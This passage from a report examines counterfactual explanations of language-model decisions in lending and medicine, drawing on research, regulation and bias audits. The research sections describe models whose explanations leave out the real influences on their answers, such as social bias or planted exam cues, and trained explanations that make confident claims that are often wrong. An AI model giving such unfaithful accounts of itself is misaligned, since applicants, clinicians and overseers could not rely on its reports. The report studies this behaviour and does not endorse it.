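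The ranking of the three models is much less certain than this case suggests. With only 30 questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases of medical exam questions suggest that rewording may also account for part of the measured effects.

Still, it is odd that the oldest model scored highest, since Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better. Matton and colleagues found part of the reason when they tested questions about social stereotypes. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, because the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the description was just as ambiguous.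 Safety training had probably taught the model to avoid judging people by their wealth, but its explanations didn't mention this. GPT-3.5 showed less of this pattern, but its explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, so its higher score doesn't mean it is safer.

### Consistency and chance

All these tests compare a model's outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2023 that this measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. For example, if the points model could explain itself and offered the payment edit, the edit would pass the check in a new conversation, even though the missed payment is only part of the reason the edit works.

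The objection limits what passing the test can prove. Failing is more informative, because an explanation that predicts "approve" when the model then answers "reject" is wrong about the model's behaviour, whatever happened inside the model. Wachter and colleagues argued that knowing how the model behaves may be enough for an applicant. Even imperfect explanations may contain useful information. A 2026 study by Mayne and others, discussed in a later section, found that they help people and programs predict a model's answers.

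Chance is a more practical problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so one run is not conclusive. Suppose a bank's model rejects the same letter in 60% of runs and approves it in 40%. After a rejection, an edit that had no effect would still appear valid in 40% of checks, because the model would approve the edited letter that often anyway.

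Choosing the most probable word at every step removes most of this randomness, but the model remains sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even deleting a comma can change an answer, and that asking for an explanation along with the decision can affect the decision. A bank that wants to explain its decisions should therefore test the exact prompt it uses to make them.

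### Finding explanations by experiment

Most of the tests so far start with a word or concept chosen in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that starts with something odd a model has done and looks for the cause. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
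2. Another language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
3. An investigating model proposes causes and tests them, usually with 5 to 15 edits of the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE runs the original model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

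In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers named "max" and "min", picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than the first, and adds the second. With 10 and 2 as inputs, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

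This is much stronger evidence than Gemma's own account would have been, and a full investigation costs about one or two dollars. But an investigation can miss a cause, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as established truth. Their evaluations use only the measured effects of the edits. They count an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by 15 or less.

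They used these results to test whether looking inside a model helps explain it. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that translate Gemma's internal activity into words. Activation oracles answer questions about that activity, natural-language autoencoders describe it in sentences, and sparse autoencoders break it into labelled features.

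None of the tools improved the predictions. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random edit that has an effect above a random one that has none, so guessing would give 0.5. The predictor scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with one of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

An example suggests why. When asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly attributed the name to Gemma's recall of one. Without those descriptions, it had correctly attributed the name to the prompt.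 The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find odd habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those habits tend to show up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the causes here were ordinary parts of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the predictor alter Gemma's internal activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading these three kinds of description, but other uses of a model's internals might do better.

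### Training a model to predict itself

If ordinary training never rewards self-prediction, one remedy is to train for it directly. Karvonen and colleagues turned CHIVE's experiments into questions for the model that had been tested in them. Each question followed one of the model's own responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 of these questions and another with 397 billion on about 40,000.

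They then gave both models a different kind of test. In some questions, a user asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. Others were exam questions with a planted cue, such as an answer supposedly from a professor. Each model had to say whether its answer would change without the opinion or cue. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates. The last column is for Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations but as an outsider.

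| Model | Test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Small Qwen | Exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Large Qwen | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Large Qwen | Exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The answer was "yes" in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. Before training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large one rarely did. Both improved after training, although it had included no tests of this kind. They also improved on new CHIVE experiments, where they came close to Opus 4.8 but didn't clearly beat it.

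That breadth is unusual. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier training method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points on tests with planted cues but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. A high score on tests with planted cues may therefore be weak evidence about the explanations a model would give for an ordinary loan decision.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The large model became better at recognising when a cue had influenced it, but the small one did not. On new experiments, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict the outcomes but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If a bank gave an applicant such an explanation, it could be worse than a vague one, because the applicant is more likely to act on it.

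Training can also change the decisions a model is learning to explain. In a trial with the small Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues added a training penalty for changes in its ordinary behaviour. The model's behaviour then barely changed, but its predictions were no better than with normal training. A lender could in principle use this method to add explanations to a model without changing which applicants it approves.

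None of this shows that the models used introspection. To test for that, Karvonen and colleagues trained the small Qwen model and a similar Llama model on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, then had both predict what Qwen would do. Private access to its own workings should have made Qwen the better predictor, but it did no better than Llama. Llama had no advantage either when they reversed the roles. This suggests that a model's account of itself deserves no more trust than any other model's account based on the same evidence.

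The question isn't settled. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and others that did find an advantage for self-prediction, with the same two models but only for planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that a model must learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private knowledge. That would take less training with a single kind of cue than with the varied behaviour that CHIVE collects.

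## What should an explanation of a credit decision do, and can a counterfactual do it?

Text can enter a lender's decision in several ways. An applicant may write a letter, as the hairdresser did. For larger loans, a bank employee may write a loan memo that explains the case to the people who approve the loan. A lender may also paste the whole file into a prompt and ask a language model to recommend a decision, an approach called prompted underwriting.

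By late 2026, banks were using AI to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Drafting a memo takes a language model, but scoring doesn't, since lenders have used statistical scorecards for decades. It is much less clear how many lenders let a language model recommend the credit decision.

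Counterfactuals are harder to test when a model writes a memo and people make the decision. Suppose a model turned the hairdresser's letter into a memo that called her income "irregular", and a committee then refused the loan. The bank could run the model again on an edited letter and see how the memo changed, but it couldn't rerun the committee's decision, so someone would have to guess what the committee would have decided after reading the new memo.

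### What American lenders must tell people

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant that she scored too low or didn't meet internal standards is not enough. The rules cover small businesses, such as a hairdresser's, as well as consumers.

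Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. But the lender must have used the factors it lists, and it may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, just because the link to creditworthiness is unclear. So if occupation was a principal reason for refusing the hairdresser, the bank could not give her the payment edit and leave out her occupation.

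Which reasons count as principal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. For scorecards, the commentary allows the lender to choose the factors on which she scored furthest below either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The pass mark in this invented scorecard is 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
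| Payment record | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Years in trade | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 76 |

Her biggest shortfall is in payment record (8 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but in income (12 points) when she is compared with everyone. A counterfactual explanation doesn't show which factor to cite, because eight more points on either would get her the loan. With three factors the lender can list both, but with hundreds the choice of comparison affects which ones appear on the notice.

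A prompted language model doesn't assign points to each factor. If the bank asks the model for its reasons, the answer may omit influential facts, as models often did in the experiments in the previous section. The bank could instead edit the letter one concept at a time and measure how much the score changes. In the earlier example, the payment edit raised the score by 0.29 and the occupation edit by 0.13, so these two facts would be the main candidates for the notice. Counterfactual edits may be more useful to a lender for finding its principal reasons than for wording the notice.

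### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with algorithms so complex that lenders can't identify the reasons for a refusal. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported the bureau's position that lenders may not use such algorithms if they then can't give specific and accurate reasons.

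Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample notice, which has entries such as "temporary or irregular employment", when the entries weren't the real reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) gives the example of "purchasing history", which was too vague. The lender would have had to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the bureau had gone against existing law and created legal uncertainty.

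The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives only general reasons: the bureau wanted to issue guidance only where that would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody should have been relying on non-binding documents. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The Act and the regulation still require specific reasons, so a lender can't defend a vague notice by pointing to the withdrawal. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular of May 2026 again requires lenders using machine learning to give specific, accurate reasons. The description closely resembles the 2022 circular, though, so Liput may mean that one.

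In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, special purpose credit programmes and deadlines for small-business lending, as described in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026). Disparate impact is liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. The amendments do not change the duty to give reasons, but the one on disparate impact affects what an applicant can do with those reasons. If the bank penalises hairdressers and most hairdressers are women, an accurate notice would reveal the practice, but the applicant might have a weaker claim against it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the new rule in court.

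### Supervisors and Colorado

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) as a framework for the examiners who check how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for what most people call AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC acknowledges that AI's opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome, and that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

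Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks is too weak. It complains that the guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Guaranteeing explanations would mostly mean enforcing existing law, since Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons, whatever technology they use. Independent audits would add more, because a notice about one applicant can't show how the bank treats others.

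In July the Federal Reserve's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how to use it (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). But in November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). That warning applies to the hairdresser's letter, because her trade suggests her gender.

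Colorado will require more starting on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let people correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and set out when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

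Showing people the data works well for a credit file, where the hairdresser might find a payment that the van company had recorded wrongly, but less well for text. If the bank's model used only her letter, the bank could meet this duty by sending the letter back to her, and she still wouldn't know which sentence had led the bank to reject her application.

### The European ruling

European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman known as CK was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, although her actual profile had led to the refusal.

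The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The main purpose of this right is to let her express her view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

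On counterfactuals, the judges said the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. They offered this as one possibility among others, not a requirement, and left the decision to the Austrian court.

The wording also fits some counterfactuals better than others. Telling the hairdresser that a clean payment record would have raised her score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the 0.50 she needed, describes the extent of the effect and gives her much more than telling her only that one edited letter would have succeeded. The explanation also has to reflect the procedure actually applied, so an edit that changes a different model's decision isn't enough, however reasonable it looks. Dun & Bradstreet's original answer to CK had a similar fault, because it didn't match the profile that led to her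 refusal.

The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that Austria could not have a general rule denying access for that reason. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This arrangement could suit counterfactuals, because an authority with access to the model could check whether the company's counterfactuals were valid. The ruling doesn't entitle CK to run altered data through the model herself.

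The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes it harder for a bank to avoid the right by having an employee sign the refusal. Under that ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

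Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers significant adverse decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

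The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the delay doesn't cover it. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that the right it grants has no effect until the classification rules apply. The question seems open until a court or the legislature settles it.

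### A reason, a counterfactual and recourse

These laws require reasons, and only the Austrian case mentions counterfactuals. Neither a reason nor a counterfactual is the same as recourse, the change that would help an applicant next time. For example, suppose the hairdresser's letter also said, "My work is seasonal, with most bookings between May and September." The bank's model rejects the letter. A tester then replaces "is seasonal" with "follows the wedding calendar", and the model approves the new version.

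The counterfactual is true, and the change is small. She would have got the loan if four new words had replaced two. But her business would be the same, with the same bookings in the same months and the same ability to repay.

The model approved the application with the new sentence, even though that sentence describes equally irregular work. If other rewordings gave the same result, the accurate reason for the denial would be that her letter contained the word "seasonal". The bank might instead tick "temporary or irregular employment" on its checklist, which any loan officer would find plausible. The bank's developers need to know the accurate reason, even though no bank would want to print it.

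Recourse would be something she could do, such as taking a winter contract at a care home to even out her income. The tester can't assume that this would work just because removing the word "seasonal" did. The model might react to the word even in a letter that also describes the winter contract.

If the bank sent her the counterfactual as advice, she could reword the letter and get the loan. That would correct a bad refusal if she can afford the repayments, but if she can't, the bank would have coached her into a debt she may default on. So a lender has good reason to check whether a change affects the likelihood of repayment before recommending it, but this doesn't justify leaving the word out of its own audit.

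### The assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) group the American notices with counterfactual explanations because both pick out a few features of a case and withhold the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only if several assumptions that people tend to overlook are true.

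One is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Revenue of £45,000" is a result, which the hairdresser could aim for by raising her prices, working Sundays or hiring an assistant. The counterfactual doesn't show which of these are realistic, and the model may treat them differently if her letter mentions them.

Advice may also assume that she can change one thing without affecting the rest. A salaried job would give her a steadier income but end her three years of self-employment, which may have raised her score. Following the advice could then lower her score. It could also harm her outside the loan application, for example if she emptied her savings to pay off the van.

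The distance measure is also a problem. Barocas and colleagues object to comparing changes only by how features are distributed in the training data, which is how Gower's distance, from the previous section, compares them. Such a formula cannot show whether a particular applicant would find it easier to earn another £5,000 or to wait a year.

Even if the hairdresser spends a year building a clean payment record, the bank may have retrained its model or raised the approval threshold by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders could promise to honour their advice, but a bank might reasonably refuse to do so if interest rates had doubled. She could also be refused for exceeding the suggested target, for example if the model approves a revenue of £45,000 but flags a jump to £60,000 as suspicious. And an explanation that covers only approval or refusal leaves out the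 interest rate, which might make the loan a bad idea even if she gets it.

These problems give the lender a good deal of power, because it chooses which of the valid explanations to give. Huang and Grote's worry that decision-makers will choose whatever suits them applies here too. To win a deposit, a bank could truthfully tell the hairdresser that £2,000 in one of its own savings accounts would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a letter from her accountant would have done the same.

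If the bank gave her every valid explanation, a long enough list would reveal much of the model, which the bank wants to keep secret, and applicants could use what it revealed to game the model. To choose the most helpful explanation instead, the bank would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect a person's autonomy may require the lender to pry into her life or decide for her what she could manage.

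One compromise that seems workable is for the bank to give the legally required reasons in full, then let her ask about changes she is considering, such as adding a guarantor or taking a smaller loan. The bank would not need to know why she asked. It could also limit the number of questions to make the model harder to copy.

### From edited features to real actions

In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that a counterfactual describes the situation people need to be in but not how to get there. They propose causal recourse, which involves searching for the action that takes the least effort and working out what else it would change.

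Their example is a bank that approves an application when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. If each feature changes separately, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that saving depends on salary, and her savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar she earns. Then a raise of $10,000 is enough:

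$$85{,}000 + 5 \times (25{,}000 + 0.3 \times 10{,}000) = 225{,}000$$

The raise in the ordinary counterfactual was two and a half times as large. An ordinary counterfactual can also understate the raise needed. If a higher salary required moving to a more expensive city, her savings might fall, and the suggested raise would then be too small.

In general, the method solves

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_a) = y'$$

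where $a$ is an action and $x_a$ is the application as it would be after the action and all its effects. This looks much like the original formula for a counterfactual edit, but the cost of acting has replaced the distance between texts. Finding $x_a$ takes the same steps of abduction, action and prediction that Toker and colleagues used for James, the nurse.

For a letter, the bank would start with an action, such as taking the winter contract. It would then work out the effects on the hairdresser's income and hours, write the letter she could truthfully send afterwards, and run the model on that letter. This would rule out replacing "seasonal" with "follows the wedding calendar", because that doesn't change her circumstances. The bank would also have to test several wordings of each letter, or the advice might depend on a phrase she doesn't use.

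The weak point is that someone has to know how much of a raise she would save, or how many wedding bookings she would lose by taking a winter job. In related work from 2020, Karimi and others proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations that link a person's circumstances, so they proposed actions that succeed with high probability instead. Lenders' records of how borrowers' finances change mostly show what tends to happen together, not what one borrower's action would cause.

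Even with perfect causal knowledge, the advice may not be good for the lender. The points model in the first section penalised the word "van". The hairdresser could sell the van and buy a car, and that might be the easiest way to get approval, but it wouldn't improve their ability to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) therefore recommends only actions that are likely to improve the outcome the model predicts, here repayment. Under that rule, a bank whose model penalises vans would have little useful advice to give, and it should fix the model before advising anyone.

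### Testing the lender instead of the applicant

Edited applications can also show how a model treats groups of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) combined data from real American mortgage applications with experimentally assigned races and credit scores, then asked language models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

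The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans, where more applications are probably borderline.

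When Bowen and colleagues told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. The models' recommendations also correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, even without special training. This makes prompted underwriting look practical, and the audit more relevant. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may behave differently with or without the instruction.

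As with the law students in Wachter and colleagues' demonstration, no single applicant could have found this pattern from her own explanation. The bank could truthfully tell a Black applicant that a higher credit score would have got her the loan, without revealing that a white applicant could have got the same loan with a lower score than she needed.

An important limit of the design is that the prompts stated the applicant's race explicitly. A bank could easily pass the same audit by leaving race out of its prompts, even if its model still responded to names, neighbourhoods or trades. An audit of the hairdresser's bank would have to edit those details too, and compare the effects with those of harmless rewordings of the same length. It would also have to use the bank's own prompt, since a single sentence of instruction removed the approval gap.

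## What can a counterfactual explanation tell a clinician or a patient?

Text models can inform several kinds of medical decision. In triage, a model reads a patient's message and recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor or having a test. In risk prediction, it reads a hospital note and estimates, for example, how likely the patient is to die in hospital. In diagnosis, it reads a written case and names the likely disease.

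Counterfactual explanations have a different use in healthcare than in lending. The hairdresser can use advice on how to get the answer she wants from the bank. A man with chest pain gains nothing from learning how to get a different answer, because he wants the correct one. He and his doctor may, however, want to know whether the model relied on the right facts.

### What clinicians want from an explanation

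Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each warning. Twelve of the 14 saw such explanations as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed against everything else they knew about the case. Half said explanations could ease mental overload or prompt a safety check.

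In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient as high risk before they decided whether to act. They needed to be able to justify the decision to themselves and to the patient.

An explanation has to help a clinician spot a model's errors, judge whether its output fits a particular patient, or justify a choice. An unfaithful explanation could fail at all of these. For example, if it leaves out the misleading phrase that raised a patient's risk score, the clinician won't know to discount the score.

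Not every clinician wants explanations. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians interviewed about heart-tracing software did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer if it was highly accurate. Six of the clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But the tool's predictions were correct in every scenario they saw, so that study can't show how well explanations would help clinicians catch a wrong one.

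Clinicians' preferences are also a poor guide to faithfulness. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, trained a classifier to predict deaths in hospital from admission notes and showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation. The most popular was a list of reasons written by GPT-4, which 15 of them ranked first. Hou and Wang had given GPT-4 the note and the predicted outcome and asked for reasons for and against. GPT-4 had no information about how the classifier worked, so its reasons could match the classifier's only by luck or because both relied on the obvious facts.

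Hou and Wang didn't test counterfactuals, but *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) did, with 15 German heart specialists and other clinicians and a model that used seven blood measurements. Twelve preferred a bar chart showing how much each measurement had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Several found the counterfactuals slow to read, and six mistook the three alternative versions of the patient for a series of measurements over time. Many still wanted counterfactuals available for doubtful cases. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores for each measurement did better than counterfactuals. Both studies used tables of measurements, and counterfactuals written as edited sentences may be easier to read.

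### Model sensitivity is not a treatment effect

Take an invented hospital note:

> Man, 78, with heart failure. Three days of shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Oxygen saturation 88%. Started on furosemide.

The drug furosemide helps the body remove excess fluid. A model trained on old notes estimates the man's risk of dying in hospital at 24%. A tester then makes three separate edits.

| Edit | Predicted risk |
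|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Delete "shortness of breath and" | 17% |
| Delete "shortness of breath and", add "No shortness of breath" | 21% |
| Delete "Started on furosemide" | 19% |

The first edit shows that the phrase "shortness of breath" adds seven percentage points to this man's predicted risk of death. It doesn't show that relieving his breathlessness would lower his actual risk by that much. His failing heart causes the breathlessness, so the phrase helps the model recognise sicker patients, but deleting it leaves his heart as it was. The edit can't distinguish between an opioid, which might ease the feeling of breathlessness without helping his heart, and furosemide, which might ease it by removing the fluid that causes it.

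The furosemide edit is more dangerous to misread. Doctors give the drug to patients whose heart failure has worsened, so in old notes it is associated with worse outcomes. Haas and colleagues used it to confirm which patients in their data had deteriorated. Deleting furosemide from the note therefore lowers the man's predicted risk, but he could die if his doctor stopped the drug.

Let $x$ be the note, $x^-$ the note without the phrase and $f$ the model's predicted risk. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if he survives, and let $T$ be 1 if he receives a treatment and 0 if he doesn't. The two quantities are

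$$\text{sensitivity} = f(x^-) - f(x)$$

$$\text{treatment effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, do(T = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, do(T = 0)]$$

Anyone who can run the model twice can calculate the sensitivity, but estimating the treatment effect takes a clinical trial or a careful comparison of treated and untreated patients. The treatment effect is the difference between what would happen to patients like this one with and without the treatment, and it doesn't depend on the model. Making the model more accurate wouldn't make the sensitivity a measure of the treatment effect. Even if the model gave the correct death rate for every kind of note, the rate could still be higher for notes that mention furosemide than for notes that don't.

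Published work sometimes blurs this distinction. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives the example of a patient whom the model would move to "low risk" if his LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL and his ST depression fell from 1.8 to 0.4. The paper presents these changes as specific goals for doctor and patient to discuss, if they are medically possible. But ST depression is a heart-tracing feature that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood, and doctors treat the blood supply, not the tracing. Lowering LDL cholesterol does prevent heart attacks, but we know that from trials, not from the model's counterfactual.

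*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* suggests using counterfactuals more carefully, by checking whether the changes in them match those seen in patients during successful antiviral treatment.

The clinicians in Haas and colleagues' study disagreed on this point. One cardiologist thought the counterfactuals showed which treatments to pursue. Another warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step".

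### Why clinical edits go wrong

Findings in a medical note tend to occur together. After the tester deletes "shortness of breath", the note still lists low oxygen and a drug for excess fluid, so a doctor would probably assume that the man was breathless. The model may make the same inference, and the edit would then understate how much breathlessness affects its prediction. If the tester deletes the other findings too, the drop in predicted risk can't be attributed to any one of them. Generated edits did badly even on Toker and colleagues' synthetic disease descriptions, where most symptoms had no effect on each other.

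Some edits describe patients who could not exist, such as when the gender of a man with prostate cancer is swapped. Unrealistic laboratory values are harder for a programmer to recognize. One of the cardiologists objected to a sodium level of 155 as "incompatible with life". People do survive that level, but no doctor would aim for it. A model has seen few or no patients like these in training, so its output for them reveals little about how it handles real patients.

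Missing information is harder to handle. If a note doesn't mention shortness of breath, the patient may have said he had none, nobody may have asked, or the doctor may not have written the answer down. A doctor would find "No shortness of breath" more reassuring than no mention of it. But in the table, the explicit denial lowers the predicted risk by only three points, while deleting the mention lowers it by seven. This model seems to react partly to the words "shortness of breath" even when "no" comes before them. A tester who tried only the deletion would miss this, so a clinical counterfactual should specify whether the patient doesn't have the finding or the note just doesn't mention it.

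### Auditing models with edited cases

Researchers also use edited cases to audit models, which doesn't require any claim about treatment. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes with no medical meaning affect triage. The researchers took questions from cancer patients and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and removed cases where gender was medically relevant, leaving 61 of 100 cancer cases and 147 of 175 posts. They then edited each text in nine ways and asked four language models whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a resource such as a test.

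The table gives the rate at which five of the edits shifted the models' recommendations, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Uncertain language | 9.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Gender swapped | 7.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Typos | 7.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Many of the shifts were towards less care. With extra spaces added, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

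Swapping the gender changed advice on managing at home about as often as adding typos or spaces did, and the margins of error of about three points overlap. This is evidence that small edits easily change the models' advice, but not that the models treat men and women differently. The evidence for a gender effect is stronger for tests and other resources, where swapping the gender changed 2.7% of recommendations and adding typos or spaces changed under 1%. But a small Llama model rewrote the texts to swap the gender and may have changed other things too, whereas a simple program inserted the typos and spaces. Yang and colleagues also found no significant gender effect in similar triage data, which is another reason for caution.

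In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar and colleagues tested how patients' social and demographic details affect models' recommendations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing these details but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments at about six to seven times the comparison rate. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

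All nine models showed these patterns. The review reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences, though some could have a medical reason, since a homeless patient can't easily recover at home. Other audits suggest that the direction of a bias depends on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women.

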